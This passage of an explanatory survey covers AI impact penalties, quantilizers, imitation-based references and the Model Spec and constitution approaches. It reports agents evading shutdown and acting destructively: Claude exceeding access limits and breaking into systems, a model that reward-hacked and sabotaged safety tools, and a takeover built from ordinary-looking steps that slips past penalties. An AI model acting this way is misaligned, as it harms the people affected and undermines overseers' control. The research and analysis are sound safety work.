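| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

At the higher threshold, the policy acts like the reference model 99.999% of the time. The rest of the time, it produces outputs rated far above their true value, but with a heavy tail this adds very little to the penalty.

Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem if they are independent of an answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty then makes true performance rise without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose scores were inflated by noise, and selecting harder for high scores brings the average quality back to where it started.

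Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. So the heavy-tailed failure probably doesn't explain the reward hacking that people see in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is errors that depend on an answer's quality, and conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why current training works as well as it does. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

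Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They use Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a \pi(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes relative entropy. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$, and a quantilizer caps this ratio. In the table, the order-2 divergence grows as the policy favours rarer outcomes, while relative entropy shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy reward closer to a more reliable one.

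Drawing $N$ answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect. No answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely, so $N = 100$ gives the same cap as $q = 0.01$. Huang and Block (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this method can hack the reward when $N$ is large. Their alternative is more pessimistic about uncertain rewards and doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

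### When the reference only imitates trusted people

These results assume that $\pi_0$ is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model trained to predict what people would do, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a large difference. Suppose people never disable an alarm, but the model predicts that they will 1% of the time. If an agent disables it 1% of the time, its relative entropy from the model's predictions is zero, but its relative entropy from people's actual behaviour is infinite.

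Even an ideal imitator has to give some weight to behaviour unlike that of the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues analyse an imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the people's past actions and gives more weight to shorter programs. One program describes the people correctly. Another matches it until an unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the past equally well, so if the second is 30 bits longer, the imitator has to give it at least about a billionth of the first one's weight.

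After the event, an agent can therefore switch to maximising reward for a one-off penalty of about 30 bits, however long it keeps acting. More data about people rules out only the events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new ones keep occurring. The ideal imitator can't be built, so the theorem is only indirect evidence of what a real language model would do.

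They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They found a fixed penalty per token hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it once it found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. So they gave the agent a total budget of relative entropy for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and the agent could collect many of them. It used most of its budget at the start to become silent, and staying silent used almost none.

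With a budget of 10 nats, the agent went silent less consistently. But even 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers go silent that often. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget, the teacher was silent for a larger share of its turns, although the average relative entropy per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total relative entropy over a conversation.

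Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the people being imitated. If one model puts the chance of disabling the alarm at 5% and another at zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the real people's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator.

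### Comparing the states an agent reaches

Small differences between actions can lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an AI that controls a diabetic patient's insulin and whose reward puts too much weight on the drug's price. The AI gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy each time, and the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

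They therefore penalise differences in how often the agent and the trusted policy visit each state and take each action there. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are these frequencies and $J(\pi,\hat r)$ is the expected proxy return, the objective is

$$J(\pi,\hat r) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right]$$

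One theorem assumes that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy visits. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1 from the trusted policy, it guarantees a true improvement of at least half a standard deviation. There is also a proof that almost no type of penalty based only on actions can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

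The table shows true rewards in three simulations, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Relative-entropy penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
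| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

A penalty on either states or actions prevents most of the damage, but in the blood sugar task only the penalty on states improves much on the trusted policy. These results are for the best of several penalty weights, chosen using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states is the same as comparing actions, so the choice matters only for agents that act over many steps.

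In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in every environment they tested. Neither method's guarantee covers states that the trusted policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

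*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested relative-entropy weights from 0 to 0.1 on language models, with an AI judge supplying the reward. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. Other recent work on language models has had some success making the reward more reliable instead. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate worked better than a relative-entropy penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to score cautiously, and the language model then did better without the penalty. It performed well despite ending up far from its reference, so a large distance from trusted behaviour doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong.

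### A takeover made of ordinary steps

None of these methods stops a takeover from earning a higher task reward. They only limit how far the agent can depart from trusted behaviour to get it, so their effectiveness depends largely on whether they can detect a plan in which every step looks normal.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point by taking over a company's computers in 100 steps, such as requesting a password or renting a server. At each step, a trusted employee would do the same thing half the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that chooses step by step could take all 100 steps. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans would almost never choose this plan, because its trusted probability is about $10^{-30}$. The relative entropy is 0.69 nats per step, or 69 nats in total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 6.9 points, which is more than the agent gains from the takeover, but with $\beta = 0.01$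 it is only 0.69 points, so the agent still comes out ahead.

The penalty adds up over a long plan, unlike a penalty that compares each step with a pause, but the total depends on what information the reference uses. If it uses only the current request, it may give renting one more server a probability of 99.9% every time, and all 100 steps together add only 0.1 nats. A reference that also uses the agent's history should give the later steps a much lower probability, because few trusted employees who already controlled most of the company's computers would ask for the rest. A penalty on visited states could also detect the takeover, provided the state description records who controls the computers.

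An imitator, however, will have seen hardly any employees in that position. Cohen and colleagues argue that in such unfamiliar situations, it has to assign some probability to behaviour that no trusted person would show.

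## Teaching language-model agents to limit side effects

Companies that build AI agents today mostly describe trusted behaviour in plain-English guidance, then train the agents to follow it. These agents are language models with tools for editing files, sending email, browsing the web and running programs. In outline, the model attempts a task, a person or another model grades the attempt against the guidance, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Developers may still use a relative-entropy penalty in this training, but the guidance and the graders' reading of it define what counts as low impact.

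### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2025) included a section on side effects in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The section was at "root" level, so neither users nor developers could override it. Within the agreed limits of a task, the assistant should "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones". Side effects include spending money, deleting files, sending emails and gaining wider access to a system. Even producing text counts, because it uses the user's time and money.

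In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant should first show the user the list of newsletters, and offer to archive the emails instead so that the user can get them back. Deleting them immediately breaks the rule, even though the user asked for it.

The Spec has no formula, but most parts of an impact penalty have a rough counterpart in it.

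| Part of an impact penalty | Counterpart in the 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|
| Baseline | What the user would expect the task to involve |
| Deviation measure | The model's judgement, guided by examples |
| Penalty weight | Actions should be proportionate to the objective |
| Treatment of helpers | Sub-agents have to work within the same limits |
| Safe fallback | Do nothing if two root-level rules conflict |

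This baseline removes much of the reason for offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI might hide a cancer cure because every patient who recovers makes the world differ from one without the AI. Under the Spec, the user asked for patients to recover, so the assistant has nothing to undo. But the fallback has a familiar weakness, which is that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for the driver of a moving car.

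OpenAI also wants the assistant to work so that someone can interrupt it or switch it off without much damage. Before an irreversible step, it should take precautions such as making a backup or trying a dry run, in case the system crashes or someone tells it to stop. Every agreed set of limits has a timer, and when it runs out the assistant has to stop until someone confirms a new set. An agent with an impact penalty, by contrast, may have an incentive to stay on so that it can keep correcting the world.

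Under the rule on power, the assistant must not adopt goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, data and credentials. It may consider them only when this is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. But instrumental convergence is about agents that want resources purely as a means to other goals, so the exception covers the case that worries people. A separate rule reduces much of this problem by banning resource acquisition, the creation of sub-agents and self-modification unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorise them.

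Some of these limits don't depend on the model's judgement. In another example, the assistant planning a trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. OpenAI wants platforms to record such limits in a form that software can check. A payment system could then block any spending over the budget. But the limits can't cover everything, and OpenAI warns that asking for approval too often would train users to approve requests automatically.

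### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly decided that only predictable effects should count as impact.

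Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved side-effect control from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports that in Claude Opus's assessment (Opus is an Anthropic model), the change makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That seems right for harm to the user's own files. It's less clear for harm to other people, because under the 2025 version the assistant was also supposed to avoid disrupting non-users, and a user can now waive a protection that mainly benefits someone else. Other rules against causing harm still apply.

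Under one root-level rule, the model should treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when someone describes the task as a simulation or an evaluation. The 2025 version had a similar rule for cases where the model was probably in a simulation, but it didn't mention cases where someone tells the model so. Mowshowitz wonders why the new rule covers only side effects, since an action's direct effects are just as real.

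The revision also prohibits the model from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This addresses the idea behind Armstrong's helper robot without requiring a mathematical definition of a helper, provided the model recognises one.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already behave this way, as it acknowledged in the 2025 Spec and again in October 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reported that OpenAI was then exploring new training methods to help its models absorb the principles.

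### Anthropic's constitution

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers developing good character and judgement to laying down strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works by itself. Pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down.

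Both companies would presumably want the assistant to check before emptying someone's inbox. They differ more in what the model should rely on in situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the revision of the Model Spec may have widened this difference. But OpenAI says it made the revision because models need judgement where instructions don't cover the situation, which suggests the difference narrowed somewhat.

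In either case, the graders judge the model's actions as well as the outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers objectives that score only outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly, but a model can still learn something different from the guidance.

### How often agents do damage

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's public test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. An automated grader scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

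These figures are very weak evidence about side effects, because the public test covers only text conversations in simple, everyday situations. OpenAI tests agents separately and internally. GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading guides against answers that people had labelled, which helps, but a model that misreads a rule may still mark its own mistakes as correct. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

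*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the report that Anthropic released with its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives Anthropic's published rates of destructive actions in tests set in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The tests used prefilling, in which the model continues from text already written for it.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive rate in Claude Code tests, with prefilling | 40–48% | 18–25% |
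| Scores for reckless tool use and deception in automated tests (lower is better) | Up to 8–9 | 1–2 |

The newer model did much better, but it was still destructive in about a fifth of the prefilled tests. Prefilling can lead a model into actions it wouldn't otherwise take, so ordinary users should see far lower rates. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and gave sub-agents improper permissions at about the same rate. It transferred data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000.

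The monitoring rates are low per response, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one long task. If each response had an independent one in 10,000 chance of getting around a restriction, about 5% of 500-response tasks would include at least one case. The real rate may be much lower, since Anthropic reported only an upper limit, although that limit covers only the cases the monitor detected.

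Neither set of figures shows whether written guidance caused the improvement, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an instruction to limit side effects, then count the changes nobody requested. The closest result so far comes from Hoang's small chess test, where a clearer instruction stopped the model from using an engine. That test involved cheating, so it's weak evidence about whether a similar instruction would stop an agent from deleting files.

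### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases from outside a simulated workshop. While Anthropic was testing Claude or using it internally, Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It also got past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

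Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The damage from submitting a web form is hard to measure. Suppose an agent submits a made-up crime report through a police website. The report changes about as many physical variables as any other web form, but most people would see at once that it could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

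Claude could presumably explain this too, as well as why it shouldn't submit a sensitive form on a real website. Unlike a robot whose formula gives a vase no value, it seems to have failed in the real case because it didn't act on knowledge it probably had. More guidance might not fix this, because a model that doesn't apply one rule may not apply the next one either.

Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the earlier incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's revised line about side effects would cover this situation, at least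 as written.

The search for those incidents also shows how hard it is to count rare failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would understate how often Claude breaks into a system when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts gave it none.

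Anthropic has since added a control that doesn't rely on Claude's restraint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What training leaves behind

Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, came to think that researchers misunderstand what a reward does. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that a trained agent doesn't automatically adopt the reward as its goal. The goals it develops depend on what it was doing and noticing when it was rewarded.

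Suppose Mickey trains a broom by subtracting a point whenever he sees water on the floor. One broom learns to keep the floor dry, while another learns to keep it dry only when Mickey is in the room. Both earn the same reward throughout training, so he can't tell from the reward which broom he has. The second may let the floor get wet once he goes to bed.

This problem affects the mathematical proposals as much as the written ones, because training a neural network with an impact penalty doesn't guarantee that it will aim to limit its impact. The planning agents in Turner's small grids were a special case, because a program calculated the penalty for each option and chose the one with the best total score. The theorems about optimal policies similarly assume that the agent maximizes the specified objective. Language models learn habits that scored well in training, and nobody can infer their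 goals from the scoring rule.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli met the same problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). In their model, an agent works for $t$ steps before it learns which reward function $R$ a person really has in mind. Its best plan maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i}\,\bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_t)\big]\right]$$

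Here $\bar R$ is the average of the rewards the person might have in mind, and the last term is how well the agent could do, on average, once it learns which one it is. Suppose a route that breaks a vase earns 1 point and a longer route that avoids the vase earns 0.8. If there is a 10% chance that the person will want the vase for something worth 5 points, breaking it gains 0.2 points but loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the longer route.

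This explains why an agent with an incomplete objective should avoid side effects. It also rewards the agent for keeping its own future abilities, much as the POWER measure does, so an agent that maximised this reward might resist shutdown. The paper acknowledges that defining low impact doesn't show how to instil it in an agent, so even a perfect formula would leave developers with the problem of the two brooms.

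IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which Anthropic researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do these things.

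Two further results in the paper concern written guidance. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. In another experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The training rewarded cheating with or without this instruction, so the instruction had changed what the model learned from being rewarded.

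That is fairly strong support for Turner's view. It's also mildly encouraging, because it means developers can use words to influence what a model learns. But the first result is a reason for caution about tests such as Guo and Wolfe's, since a model that gives good answers in conversation may still behave badly as an agent with access to someone's files.

### Judgement without a guarantee

The best argument for the written approach is that it uses what language models have already learned about people. Relative reachability can treat a person's death like the loss of a television, and a penalty on mass can favour poison over oxygen. If a language model is told whose bathwater is in Armstrong's bucket, designers don't need to assign the water a special weight. Designers spent years looking for a measure that would separate important changes from unimportant ones, and current models can often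 do this from a short description.

Language-model agents can also consult the user. An impact penalty gives an agent a number for each plan, whereas a model following OpenAI's guidance can tell the user that a step is hard to reverse and propose a different one. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a high penalty should lead to something similar.

The approach has no equivalent of the quantilizer's bound, which limits expected harm whichever actions turn out to be harmful. Testing can't easily replace that bound. If an agent completes 1,000 varied tasks without a destructive change, its true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 over a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the tests, which is least likely to hold for a much more capable agent or one with new kinds of access.

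Stronger optimisation makes this worse. A model that tries a few obvious ways to do a task will mostly consider plans its training covered. If developers train it harder to finish tasks, or have it search through thousands of plans, it is more likely to find one that a grader would approve but the user would hate. The grader's judgement then serves as the deviation measure, and the agent can exploit its mistakes in the same way.

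I think the written approach is clearly better for tasks like tidying inboxes, where the harms are familiar and a person can usually notice and repair them. Evidence from such tasks doesn't show how the same training would affect an agent that could gain a lot by ignoring it.

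## One decision scored under each objective

The objectives are easier to compare when they all score the same choice. In this example, which is invented, as are its numbers, a workshop robot has to fetch a part from a storeroom. Either of the two people in the building might switch the robot off. The robot has five plans to choose from.

| Plan | Chance of fetching the part | Chance of staying switched on |
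|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fetch carefully | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fetch fast and break a vase | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the off switch, then fetch | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lock both people in place, then fetch | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The careful plan fails only if someone switches the robot off. The fast plan leaves less time for that. The last two plans nearly rule out a shutdown, but each has a 1% chance of failing for another reason.

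If only the task counts, the robot disables its switch. Disabling the switch scores only 0.09 points more than fetching carefully, locking people up 0.07 more, and breaking the vase 0.05 more. A penalty makes the careful plan best if it lowers each of those three scores by more than its margin.

The next table gives the score of each plan under each objective. The two rows about options are in bits and don't count success at the task. The other rows give the chance of fetching the part minus a penalty.

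| Objective | Nothing | Careful | Fast | Disable | Lock | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Disable |
| World entropy | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.97 | Lock |
| Robot's own options (bits) | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.94 | Disable |
| Human options (bits per person) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Nothing or careful |
| Listed variables | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.57 | Careful |
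| Reachability, if switch and locks are reversible | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Disable |
| Attainable utility, λ = 2 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.15 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Careful |
| Attainable utility, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.93 | Disable |
| Trusted behaviour | −0.06 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.59 | Careful |

### Entropy and options

Under the world entropy objective, the robot loses 0.05 points per bit of entropy. If each person could be in any of four rooms, their locations add 2 bits each, or 4 bits in total. Locking both people in place removes all 4 bits.

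The result depends on counting people's movements as disorder. The size of the penalty per bit hardly matters, because locking scores best at any penalty above 0.005. If the designer leaves people's whereabouts out of the description, the robot disables its switch instead. The careful plan doesn't score best at any penalty, because it leaves the same 4 bits as disabling the switch and succeeds less often. The calculation ignores uncertainty about whether the part arrives and whether the robot stays on. Including it would add less than 1 bit to any plan, and locking would still score best.

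For the robot's own options, suppose it can bring about any of eight outcomes while it is on, which is 3 bits of empowerment. The logarithm of the number of reachable states, for which *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a proof, applies only when outcomes are certain. Here the robot might be switched off whatever it does, so the calculation has to subtract that noise. With a 90% chance of staying on and all eight outcomes equally likely, the result has 3.17 bits of entropy. Of these, 0.47 bits remain even when we know which outcome the robot was aiming for:

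$$3.17 - 0.47 = 2.70 = 0.90 \times 3$$

So the robot's empowerment is 3 bits times its chance of staying on, and disabling the switch scores highest. Adding the task to the objective wouldn't help, because disabling the switch is also the best plan for the task.

This result assumes that a switched-off robot has no options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a small example of a "dead" state, which the agent can't leave. Every action there has the same outcome, so empowerment is zero however far ahead the agent looks. If people always switched the robot back on soon enough for it to reach any of the eight outcomes, all five plans would score 3 bits and the robot would gain nothing by protecting itself.

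The human options row is scored using a list of goals people might have. Suppose each person can decide three things: whether the robot runs, whether the vase stays whole, and whether to leave the building. These choices combine into eight possible goals, or 3 bits. Disabling the switch removes one choice, breaking the vase removes another, and locking a person in place removes all three.

Doing nothing ties with fetching carefully because nobody's list includes having the part. Suppose people might want each of the eight outcomes either with the part or without it. Under the formula that Heitzig and Potham use, which squares each chance of success, the careful plan is then worth

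$$\log_2\left(8 + 8 \times 0.90^2\right) = 3.86 \text{ bits}$$

per person. Doing nothing stays at 3 bits and disabling the switch comes to 2.99, so the careful plan wins outright.

The goal list determines whether the robot fetches the part and whether it breaks the vase on the way. If the second choice on the list concerns which music to play rather than the vase, the fast plan also scores 3 bits in the original version and joins the tie. If the part is useful as well, the fast plan scores 3.93 bits, more than the careful plan.

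Heitzig and Potham's robot also chooses "softly", so it sometimes takes a worse plan. For two people, with the inequality setting $\xi = 1$, their aggregate gives 2 bits each to doing nothing and fetching carefully, and 1 bit to disabling the switch. If the robot considers only this one step and $\beta_r = 5$, it does nothing 48.5% of the time, fetches carefully 48.5%, disables the switch 1.5%, and breaks the vase 1.5%.

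Both people have the same number of bits under every plan, so the example doesn't test how the robot weighs one person against another. A robot that counted only one person's options could lock up the other without lowering its score. That would be an extreme case of the harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues measured.

### Impact penalties

The listed-variables penalty follows Armstrong and Levinstein but uses only four variables: the vase, the wiring of the off switch and the freedom of each of the two people. Each change subtracts 0.2 points from a plan's score, so locking both people up loses 0.4 points and the careful plan loses none. If the penalty counted only the largest single change, locking them up would score 0.77 instead of 0.57, and the careful plan would still score highest.

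It scores highest only because the switch is on the list. If the switch weren't listed, disabling it would incur no penalty and score 0.99. The designer has to think of listing the switch's wiring itself. Listing whether the robot is running isn't an alternative, because Armstrong and Levinstein exclude variables too closely tied to whether the AI was turned on.

The much longer list that Armstrong and Levinstein propose might reveal an AI taking over a country, but cutting a wire in a workshop could easily leave everything else on the list unchanged.

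The reachability penalty is 0.4 times the share of states that the robot can no longer reach. The vase, the switch and the two people's locations give 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 states. Breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.2. If the robot can reconnect the switch and unlock the doors, all states stay reachable under the other two plans, so their penalty is zero.

Here the best plan depends on what the robot can undo:

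| What is permanent, besides the broken vase | Disable | Lock | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.97 | Disable |
| The disabled switch | 0.79 | 0.97 | Lock |
| The disabled switch and the locks | 0.79 | 0.60 | Careful |

An experiment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* fits this pattern. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agents did not disable their off switch, probably because that would have been irreversible.

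Penalising gains in reachability as well as losses doesn't make the careful plan score highest when everything but the vase is reversible. Disabling the switch makes the robot 10 percentage points more likely to stay on, which raises its average reachability by about 0.1. The penalty is about 0.04, and disabling the switch still scores highest, at 0.95.

Locking people up doesn't worsen the score in the first two rows of the table because the measure doesn't include what those people can reach. Yang and colleagues also point out this weakness.

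For attainable utility, the robot has two auxiliary goals, staying on and keeping the vase intact. If it does nothing, it can expect to score 0.90 on the first and 1 on the second. The penalty is λ times the sum of the changes from those scores. Disabling the switch changes the first score by 0.10, locking people up changes it by 0.08, and the fast plan changes the two scores by a total of 1.05.

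Disabling the switch gains 0.09 points over the careful plan but adds a penalty of 0.10λ, so the careful plan scores higher only when the penalty weight λ is above 0.9. This threshold hardly depends on how likely people are to use the switch. If they switched the robot off half the time, disabling the switch would gain 0.49 points and add a penalty of 0.50λ, which would raise the threshold only to 0.98.

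The version that Turner and colleagues tested also divides the penalty by the total score for doing nothing, which is 1.90 here. This raises the threshold to 1.71 without changing the winner at either weight in the table. Their default weight was 0.67, at which this robot would disable its switch. (The comparison is loose, because finishing the task in their grids ended the episode and so incurred a penalty of its own.)

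In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticise the original method for offering no principled way to choose the weight λ to meet a safety target. Turner and colleagues say only that, loosely speaking, λ can express how badly specified the designer thinks the task reward might be. Gradually lowering the weight from a high value works here. The careful plan changes neither auxiliary goal, so the robot fetches the part carefully at any weight above the threshold, and the designer can stop lowering the weight immediately.

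### Distance from trusted people

In the last row, trusted people choose the five plans with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.099, 0.0005 and 0.0005, in the order of the first table. If the robot always takes one plan, its relative entropy from their behaviour is $\ln(1/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the trusted probability of that plan. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, the careful plan scores

$$0.90 - 0.05 \ln\frac{1}{0.60} = 0.874$$

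Disabling the switch loses 0.38 points because trusted people do it only once in 2,000 choices, so it scores 0.61.

A robot that can choose among its plans at random scores slightly higher, at 0.893. The best mixture is to fetch carefully 69% of the time, fetch fast 31% of the time and disable the switch 0.35% of the time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this kind of mixture as an update of beliefs that starts from the trusted probabilities and treats the rewards as evidence. After the update, the robot is about seven times as likely as trusted people to disable the switch, though it still rarely does so.

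The careful plan wins only if the task scores are roughly right. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for disabling the switch. That plan still scores 4.62 after the penalty, and even a robot that mixes its plans will choose it almost every time. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed errors in the reward models they tested, so very large mistakes may be uncommon, but any mistaken score above about 1.25 is enough for disabling the switch to beat the careful plan.

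A quantilizer would be much less sensitive to the mistake. With $q = 0.1$, it fetches fast 99% of the time, disables the switch 0.5% of the time and locks people up 0.5% of the time. These figures are the same whether disabling the switch scores 0.99 points or 5 under the proxy, because no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was among trusted people. But the robot nearly always breaks the vase.

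Errors in the trusted probabilities, the problem Cohen and colleagues raise, matter less in this example. The careful plan still wins if trusted people would in fact never disable the switch. With correct task scores, the plan that disables the switch would win only if the imitator assigned disabling it a probability of about one in ten or more.
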